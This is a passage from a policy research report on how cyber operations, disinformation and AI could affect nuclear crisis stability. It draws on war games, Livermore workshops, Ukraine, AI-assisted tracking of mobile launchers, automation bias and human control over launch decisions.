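The most relevant test is a war game with 580 players, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used to study cyber threats to nuclear weapons. Schneider told The Record that in these exercises groups of four to six people usually take roles such as head of state or finance minister and discuss what to do in a crisis. The researchers tested three predictions:

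- Uncertainty about the technology makes players strike first.
- The same uncertainty makes them cautious.
- Certainty encourages them to attack the opponent's nuclear forces.

Schneider and colleagues found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons preemptively. Overconfidence was more dangerous, because players who trusted their own cyber capabilities were drawn to more aggressive campaigns against the other side's nuclear forces. These findings count against the idea that a state would launch out of fear after finding malware, and support the worry, raised at Livermore in 2019, about an attacker that believes it has a secret advantage.

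A war game cannot reproduce the fear of losing a real city, and participants in 2018 warned that reactions would differ between groups and over time. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises* (2022) pointed out that no two nuclear-armed peers had yet used cyber operations against each other during a military crisis.

In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that the effect of cyber capabilities depends on the political situation. When relations are fairly calm, a cyberattack can release pressure by giving a government an option short of violence. In an acute crisis, the same capabilities can speed up the move to war. If they are right, the long record of restraint is compatible with fears of escalation, because it comes mostly from the conditions in which restraint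 was easiest.

### How false information could affect a nuclear crisis

Schneider considers cyberattacks most dangerous for escalation when they exploit trust in data to degrade decision-making. A rival can also mislead decision-makers without breaking into any system, by spreading false information through the news and social media. In the final panel of the 2018 AI workshop, some participants suggested that AI-supported bots and fake news could distort public opinion and interfere with communication during a conflict, especially where public opinion has political power. Leaders might then make decisions about war based on invented stories. The participants noted that India and Pakistan would face the same danger as the larger powers.

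Kerr and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard made a similar argument in the seventh chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a book that Harold Trinkunas, Herbert Lin and Benjamin Loehrke edited for Stanford's Hoover Institution. The chapter is more about social media and digital news than AI. The Hoover Institution's *About the Editors and Contributors* (2020) lists Kerr's affiliations as Stanford and the think tank New America and does not mention Livermore, so the chapter is evidence of Kerr's views, not the center's.

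In the opening chapter of *Retweets to Midnight*, Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas (2020) imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 with modern media. They suggest that private analysts with satellite images might have revealed the Soviet missiles four days before President Kennedy learned of them. Disgruntled officials might have leaked the military's plan to invade Cuba, and Kennedy might have lost the freedom to choose which of Khrushchev's letters to answer.

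Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr use the Cuban missile crisis to explain why time matters. Kennedy and Khrushchev both reacted aggressively at first and later became more cautious. Kennedy had six days to deliberate before addressing the public, partly because the White House persuaded two newspapers to delay their stories. A president today might have to respond to rumors from the first hour, while voters and the enemy watched for any sign of hesitation. But modern technology might also have prevented the crisis, since satellites would probably have detected the missiles earlier.

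The chapter describes several ways false information could make a crisis worse, starting with public pressure. An unverified report of a nuclear explosion in disputed territory could lead the public to demand action before anyone had checked it, and a third party that wanted a war could spread such a report. Stockton describes a more deliberate version, in which China or Russia uses personalized messages to convince Americans that defending an ally will bring them terrible suffering. In 2014 the Internet Research Agency tried a hoax of this kind on a small scale, spreading false reports of a chemical plant explosion in Louisiana. Local officials quickly reassured residents, but that would have been harder if a cyberattack had caused a real leak at the same time.

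False information can also reach leaders directly. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr argue that people who must process large amounts of material under stress rely more on their existing biases. A rival could exploit this by planting misleading evidence where it knows the other side's intelligence services look, or by making officials doubt that their own weapons would work. The effect would vary with the leader. The authors contrast an American president who seemed to have little interest in intelligence with a Russian president who reportedly took in little other information.

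Their greatest concern was communication between rivals. In 1962, messages between leaders took hours to arrive. Leaders today can usually reach each other at once but may not believe what they hear. A government that has repeatedly denied operations it obviously carried out will find it harder to convince anyone that a particular intrusion was only espionage. If it truthfully explained the malware in the nuclear network over the hotline, its rival might therefore not believe it.

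Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr reasoned from history and psychology and did not measure any of these effects. They called for research on how the information environment changes decisions about war. Jablanski and colleagues considered the psychological evidence about public opinion suggestive but not conclusive, and acknowledged that social media may reveal existing opinions more than it changes them.

### Ukraine as a test

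Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let researchers compare these fears with events. The war involved Russian nuclear threats and many false stories aimed at NATO countries, though it was not a direct clash between nuclear powers. CGSR held a workshop on the subject that September, more than two years after Kerr had left. *Countering the “Information Confrontation” Strategies of Russia and China* (Kucharski, Albertson and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the discussion.

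Russia falsely claimed that Ukraine's leaders were Nazis and that the United States ran biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and a crude deepfake video impersonated President Zelensky. Many participants thought Russia's campaign had largely failed in the West. Ukrainians filled social media with their own jokes and emotional stories. Washington released intelligence about the coming invasion so that people would hear the rebuttal before the Russian version, an approach close to Lin's idea of "inoculation".

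Russia did better in occupied parts of Ukraine, where its stories spread, and in Africa and the Middle East, where its messages about food and energy had some success. The claim about biological laboratories also gained some followers in the West. But the workshop participants had no agreed way to measure the effects of either side's efforts, and a popular story does not necessarily change what governments do.

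Participants thought Russian leaders had apparently begun to believe their own lies about Ukraine, which is the clearest sign that falsehoods influenced decisions. They also thought these leaders had probably overestimated their ability to win the information contest as they had in Crimea in 2014. Jablanski and colleagues describe an earlier case from another chapter of *Three Tweets to Midnight*. Russian officials spread a false story that the United States could use its missile defense sites in Europe to launch nuclear weapons at Moscow, and Russian arms control negotiators came to believe it. Neither case is certain, because outsiders cannot easily distinguish sincere belief from a bargaining position. Still, both suggest that a government may be more vulnerable to its own propaganda than to a rival's, a risk that defenses against foreign influence do not reduce.

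One participant in the 2022 workshop also warned against calling every hostile message disinformation. Bluffing and nuclear threats are a normal part of deterrence, and Russia's complaints about NATO probably reflect real fears. If Western officials dismissed a genuine nuclear warning as propaganda, Moscow might take a more dangerous step to show that it was serious.

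## How AI could affect nuclear deterrence

Kerr studied how false or doubtful information could push leaders toward war, while colleagues at Livermore asked whether AI could help one state find and destroy another's nuclear weapons. Gasser and colleagues recorded the discussion at the September 2018 workshop, and Zachary Davis, a senior fellow at the center, took it further in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2019). Davis drew on ideas developed for the workshop, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. Both rely mostly on theory, and Gasser and colleagues acknowledged that direct evidence was scarce.

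### Finding and destroying hidden weapons

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them, as with missiles in concrete silos, or by hiding them on trucks and submarines that keep moving. Hiding works only if the enemy's sensors and analysis, known as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), cannot find and follow the weapons.

Satellites and drones collect far more images than analysts can study, and Davis thought AI was a natural fit for this problem. The Pentagon's Project Maven already used image recognition to help locate Islamic State fighters. Davis also cited a Defense Science Board study which found that integrated systems of sensors and weapons were well suited to targeting the missile batteries that Russia and China would deploy to keep American forces at a distance. A system that can track those batteries could also look for nuclear launchers.

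Workshop participants worried that combining this kind of ISR with accurate conventional weapons might let an advanced power disarm a rival without using nuclear weapons. Missile defense would add to the danger. Existing defenses could not stop a full retaliatory strike by a major power, but they might stop the few missiles that survived a first strike, and AI could help track those missiles.

These fears predated the workshop. Loss put on the reading list a 2017 article in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that more accurate weapons had made it harder to protect nuclear forces by hardening them, and that better remote sensing had made it harder to hide them.

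### How many launchers would survive

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows how effective such an attack would have to be. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each, and an attack destroys each launcher with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. The last column adds a missile defense that stops half of the surviving missiles.

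| Chance of destroying each launcher (p) | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that no missile gets through the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 95% |

An attack with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher almost never destroys them all. Even if that chance is 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives and can fire back, and one nuclear missile can destroy a city. Davis likewise wrote that a strike that removed "all but a few" of an enemy's weapons would still carry catastrophic risks.

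The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, though. Real failures often have a common cause, such as a broken data link or a type of decoy that the recognition software misidentifies. If the same software examines every image, it may make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose the tracking system works perfectly in 90% of attacks and fails completely in the other 10%, leaving all 100 launchers intact. Each launcher still has a 90% chance of destruction and ten still survive on average, but the chance of destroying all of them is now 90% instead of 1 in 38,000. Correlated failures therefore make a disarming strike more feasible than the table implies, but make its failure far worse. The attacker would have trouble predicting the outcome, because nobody can rehearse the attack against the real target.

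Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, gives good reasons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) to think that p is nowhere near 0.99 against a large mobile force. Better AI alone would not solve the attacker's problems. The attacker has to follow all the trucks across a large country at once, send their locations to the weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender does everything possible to hide them. Submarines are even harder targets, because small underwater drones have little power and communicate poorly through water, and even watching the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a huge number of sensors.

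Roberts had similarly concluded in CGSR's 2021 survey of the literature that nothing in development promised to fully eliminate an enemy's ability to retaliate, so the effect on the threshold for nuclear use would probably be marginal.

AI may also help the side that is hiding. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception and become a "fog of war machine". In the example, better decoys would lower p.

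### Why belief in a disarming strike could be enough

Participants in 2018 thought it was premature to talk of an actual ability to disarm a rival, but that it could be destabilizing if a country merely believed an adversary was considering disarming it. A government has to plan for what the other side may be able to do, and it cannot inspect the other side's software. It might raise its alert level, buy more mobile launchers or adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Launch on warning protects the ability to retaliate, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

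Davis and the workshop participants both pointed to Vladimir Putin's boast in March 2018 that Russia's new weapons could evade any missile defense. They saw it as an effort to preserve assured retaliation. Putin's boast is reasonable evidence that a state will respond to a capability its rival doesn't yet have, but it is weaker evidence about AI, since Russia was mainly complaining about American missile defense and long-range strike weapons.

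In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, a later paper partly from CGSR, Krause, Peh and Warren report that the Chinese establishment seems to fear that AI could undermine its second-strike capability. They also warn that China's vagueness about its own military AI could worry others.

Deterrence also depends on the attacker's beliefs. Davis recalled that before Pearl Harbor the United States knew Japan could send a force across the Pacific but misjudged how much risk Tokyo would accept. Even if a sound technical estimate finds that a disarming strike would probably fail, a desperate or overconfident leader might still attempt one.

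### Faster decisions and corrupted data

AI could also make a crisis more dangerous by speeding it up. Like Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, Davis used the Cuban missile crisis to show the value of time. Three days into it, General Curtis LeMay told President Kennedy that he saw no solution except direct military action, but diplomacy ended the crisis ten days later. Battlefield AI, as planners imagined it when Davis was writing, would take no account of negotiations, and the fighting might move faster than diplomacy could.

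A fast conventional war could create pressure to use nuclear weapons even if AI had no role in nuclear forces. Gasser and colleagues described an enemy facing an "escalate-or-lose situation", and Davis thought Russia or China might use nuclear weapons rather than accept defeat by AI-assisted American forces. Davis also hoped that AI would strengthen conventional deterrence in Europe and Asia, but the same advantage that might prevent a war might also make it more dangerous if it came.

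Horowitz is less worried about this because nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so a rapid loss would not necessarily undermine deterrence. The exception is a country whose conventional and nuclear forces share a command network, since a conventional attack could also threaten its nuclear forces. Herbert Lin, Kerr's co-author on information warfare, adds in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI system authorized to attack satellites could create the same danger even if no nuclear force used AI.

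The other major concern was mistaken data. Participants in 2018 noted that an enemy could alter data too subtly for a person or a neural network to detect. They feared that a system might then hit the wrong target and widen a war. To show how much a targeting error can matter, they cited the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which did not involve AI.

The problem is worse in early warning because developers have no real nuclear attacks to train a system on and would have to use simulations. Lin describes a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape somehow ended up in an operational American warning computer. An AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because the tape was designed to look like one. To recognize the false alarm, someone had to consider information from outside the sensors.

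In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided that the system had malfunctioned and reported that instead. A future officer might find it harder to doubt a warning system because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz describes experiments in which people using a very reliable but imperfect aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid missed and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

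### How AI could make deterrence safer

Participants also saw ways AI could reduce these dangers. It could improve signal processing in early-warning radars, and better malware detection would make intrusions into nuclear command networks less frightening. Davis added that AI helps scientists check the reliability of nuclear weapons without test explosions. Davis also argued that competition could be stabilizing if it preserved a balance of power, because rivals would eventually acquire similar systems.

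Software that recognizes a launch or exposes a false alarm sooner could give leaders more time to think. But reducing one kind of error can increase another. In an article listed in Loss's bibliography, Lora Saalman argued that Chinese analysts worried most about failing to detect a stealthy attack. Measures to prevent that could also make China more likely to mistake something else for an attack.

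Lin considers a use of AI less risky if mistakes would do little harm, people have time to check the output, there is a clear right answer to compare it with, and the rest of the system works without the AI. Predicting when missile parts will need replacement and planning a cruise missile's route before a war meet most of these conditions. Early warning is riskier because a mistake could be disastrous and people may have only minutes to check the output. Lin also argues that an error in a warning system would matter less in a country without vulnerable silo-based missiles, because that country has less reason to launch on warning.

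### The disagreement over an arms race

Some participants in 2018 said an AI arms race had already begun. Each government worried about what the others were gaining, so it felt compelled to compete, which gave the others more reason to worry. Gasser and colleagues compared this to the arms race instability of the Cold War.

Others thought people had exaggerated the consequences of AI. They said it was not ready for "prime time", at least in the near term, because the data were unreliable, neural networks made strange mistakes and nobody could explain how the networks reached their conclusions. They thought using AI in lethal weapons would be premature.

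The two positions can both be true, since governments can race to acquire a technology that doesn't yet work well. That combination may be the most dangerous one if fear of falling behind leads them to use the technology too early. Horowitz makes a similar argument about the life cycle of a technology. At first people expect too much of it and trust it too readily. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves. Expectations match performance only with experience. The risk is greatest when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious flaws.

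Horowitz acknowledges that there is no evidence yet to test how this affects nuclear stability. The model is still useful because it explains how AI could be dangerous at one time and helpful at another, though governments can't use it to determine which stage they are in.

### Who controls a launch

The workshop's participants concluded that no near-term use of AI would fundamentally change the logic of deterrence. They saw AI as an enabling technology, one that improves many other systems, rather than as a disruptive technology in its own right, and Lonergan and Horowitz still take this view. The participants also thought it highly unlikely that any leader would knowingly give a machine authority to launch nuclear weapons, because both democratic and autocratic leaders want to keep that power for themselves.

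Official statements since then support the conclusion about launch authority. Lin lists commitments to human control from the United States, Britain and France, and a joint affirmation of the principle by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, but no Russian commitment. The conclusion also has support across American politics. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

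The word "knowingly" is the weak point. Lin imagines AI processing all the data from satellites and radars and presenting the president with a confident recommendation to launch. A human still makes the final decision, so the government has kept its promise, but the president knows only what the AI has reported. Lin prefers terms such as "meaningful human control", which at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to do.

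Frightened governments may also be more willing to delegate than the participants assumed. By most accounts, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Perimeter did not use AI, and experts disagree about whether it was ever fully deployed. Krause and colleagues point to a less familiar result from the war game that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran. Teams did not rush to strike first, but those with cyber vulnerabilities in their nuclear command systems were willing to "sacrifice safety and control" by relying on automation and "dead hand" orders, which arrange for retaliation even if the leaders are dead.

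The result fits Horowitz's main prediction that states confident in their second-strike capability will take fewer dangerous risks with AI. North Korea and perhaps Pakistan would be more tempted by automation than the United States. Russia has shown interest in nuclear-armed drones, and Horowitz suggests its conventional weakness may be why. If this is right, American progress in finding hidden weapons could encourage rivals to automate theirs, even if the United States never automated its own.

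### Whether agreements could help

Participants in 2018 thought verifying limits on AI would be nearly impossible because most of the technology has civilian uses. Lin's more recent analysis strengthens this conclusion. Satellites can detect a missile silo or a submarine under construction, but not what a program does. Inspectors would have to examine the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose.

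Horowitz suggests more modest steps, such as a shared commitment to human control of launches and an agreement to exchange information about autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. These would help mainly where both sides already want to avoid an accident. They would do less to restrain a state trying to find its rival's submarines. Horowitz notes that the states that feel most vulnerable may be the least willing to give up automatic retaliation.

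### Later research at the center

Roberts found in 2021 that almost every hypothesis about the disruptive effects of new technologies had produced a counter-hypothesis, and that the lack of data would make the debates hard to settle. Roberts also criticized the most alarming accounts for assuming that all the technologies would mature at about the same time.

Durkalec, Peczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear Decision-Making, Complexity, and Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, looked at how AI, cyber operations, space systems and other technologies might combine between 2025 and 2030. They followed a regional war through five decisions: whether to make nuclear threats, use a few nuclear weapons, respond to limited use, widen the attacks, and launch an all-out strike. The same technology could have opposite effects at different points. Early in a war, good intelligence might reassure a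 leader that no nuclear attack was coming. After the first nuclear strikes, much of the network that gathered it might be gone, and leaders would judge any surviving AI advisory system partly by how well it had performed so far.

Durkalec and colleagues also thought political, moral and emotional considerations might outweigh technology. This is a sensible correction to studies that examine one weapon at a time, but a framework in which every effect can go either way makes few testable predictions.

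Krause and colleagues ask whether a technology changes a state's real or perceived advantages, adds uncertainty or affects communication between rivals. By these criteria, Russia's use of AI could have mixed effects. Russian leaders expect AI in early-warning systems to make their nuclear forces less vulnerable, which could be stabilizing if the systems work. But Russian strategists also see AI as a tool for producing convincing false information, which could make rivals doubt even genuine signals.

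### What has changed since 2018

Doubts about AI's basic competence are now largely outdated. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can already solve major problems. Military uses have also advanced. In 2018, participants noted that the United States kept AI apart from systems designed to cause physical destruction. In 2025, Lonergan pointed to drones that maneuver, evade countermeasures and close in on targets autonomously.

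AI is also moving closer to use in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* predicts that American forces will first use it in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools. According to the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command and communication systems, and AI is likely to enter such systems over the next decade.

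AI's reliability in war is much less certain. A mathematical proof can be checked, but the operators of a warning system might never learn whether it was right. The system would also face an enemy trying to fool it, in conditions nobody has experienced. Lonergan adds that the people who build generative models still struggle to trace how the models reach an answer. Success in other fields therefore makes militaries more likely to adopt AI, but it is poor evidence that AI would work in a nuclear crisis.

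Lonergan is skeptical of sweeping claims in either direction. An autonomous weapon may make a threat more believable, but it also makes it harder to promise that an opponent who backs down will be safe. Speed has the same drawback because a very fast attack may be impossible to call off. AI could prevent miscalculation if it really does make information more accurate.

Much of this cautious literature deliberately leaves out the most extreme possibility, artificial general intelligence, which could solve new problems without detailed instructions. Horowitz considers only systems built for specific tasks, as does the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025), and Lonergan concentrates on existing technology. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could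 end the long period in which no nuclear power could disarm a rival without suffering devastating retaliation.

Finding every truck and submarine is still difficult in practice, but the obstacles are engineering problems that advanced AI might help solve. Horowitz accepts that the danger of disarming strikes would grow if AI and related technologies improved faster than most experts assume. AI has outpaced forecasts in at least some fields, but it is unclear whether batteries, underwater sensors and communications will do the same.
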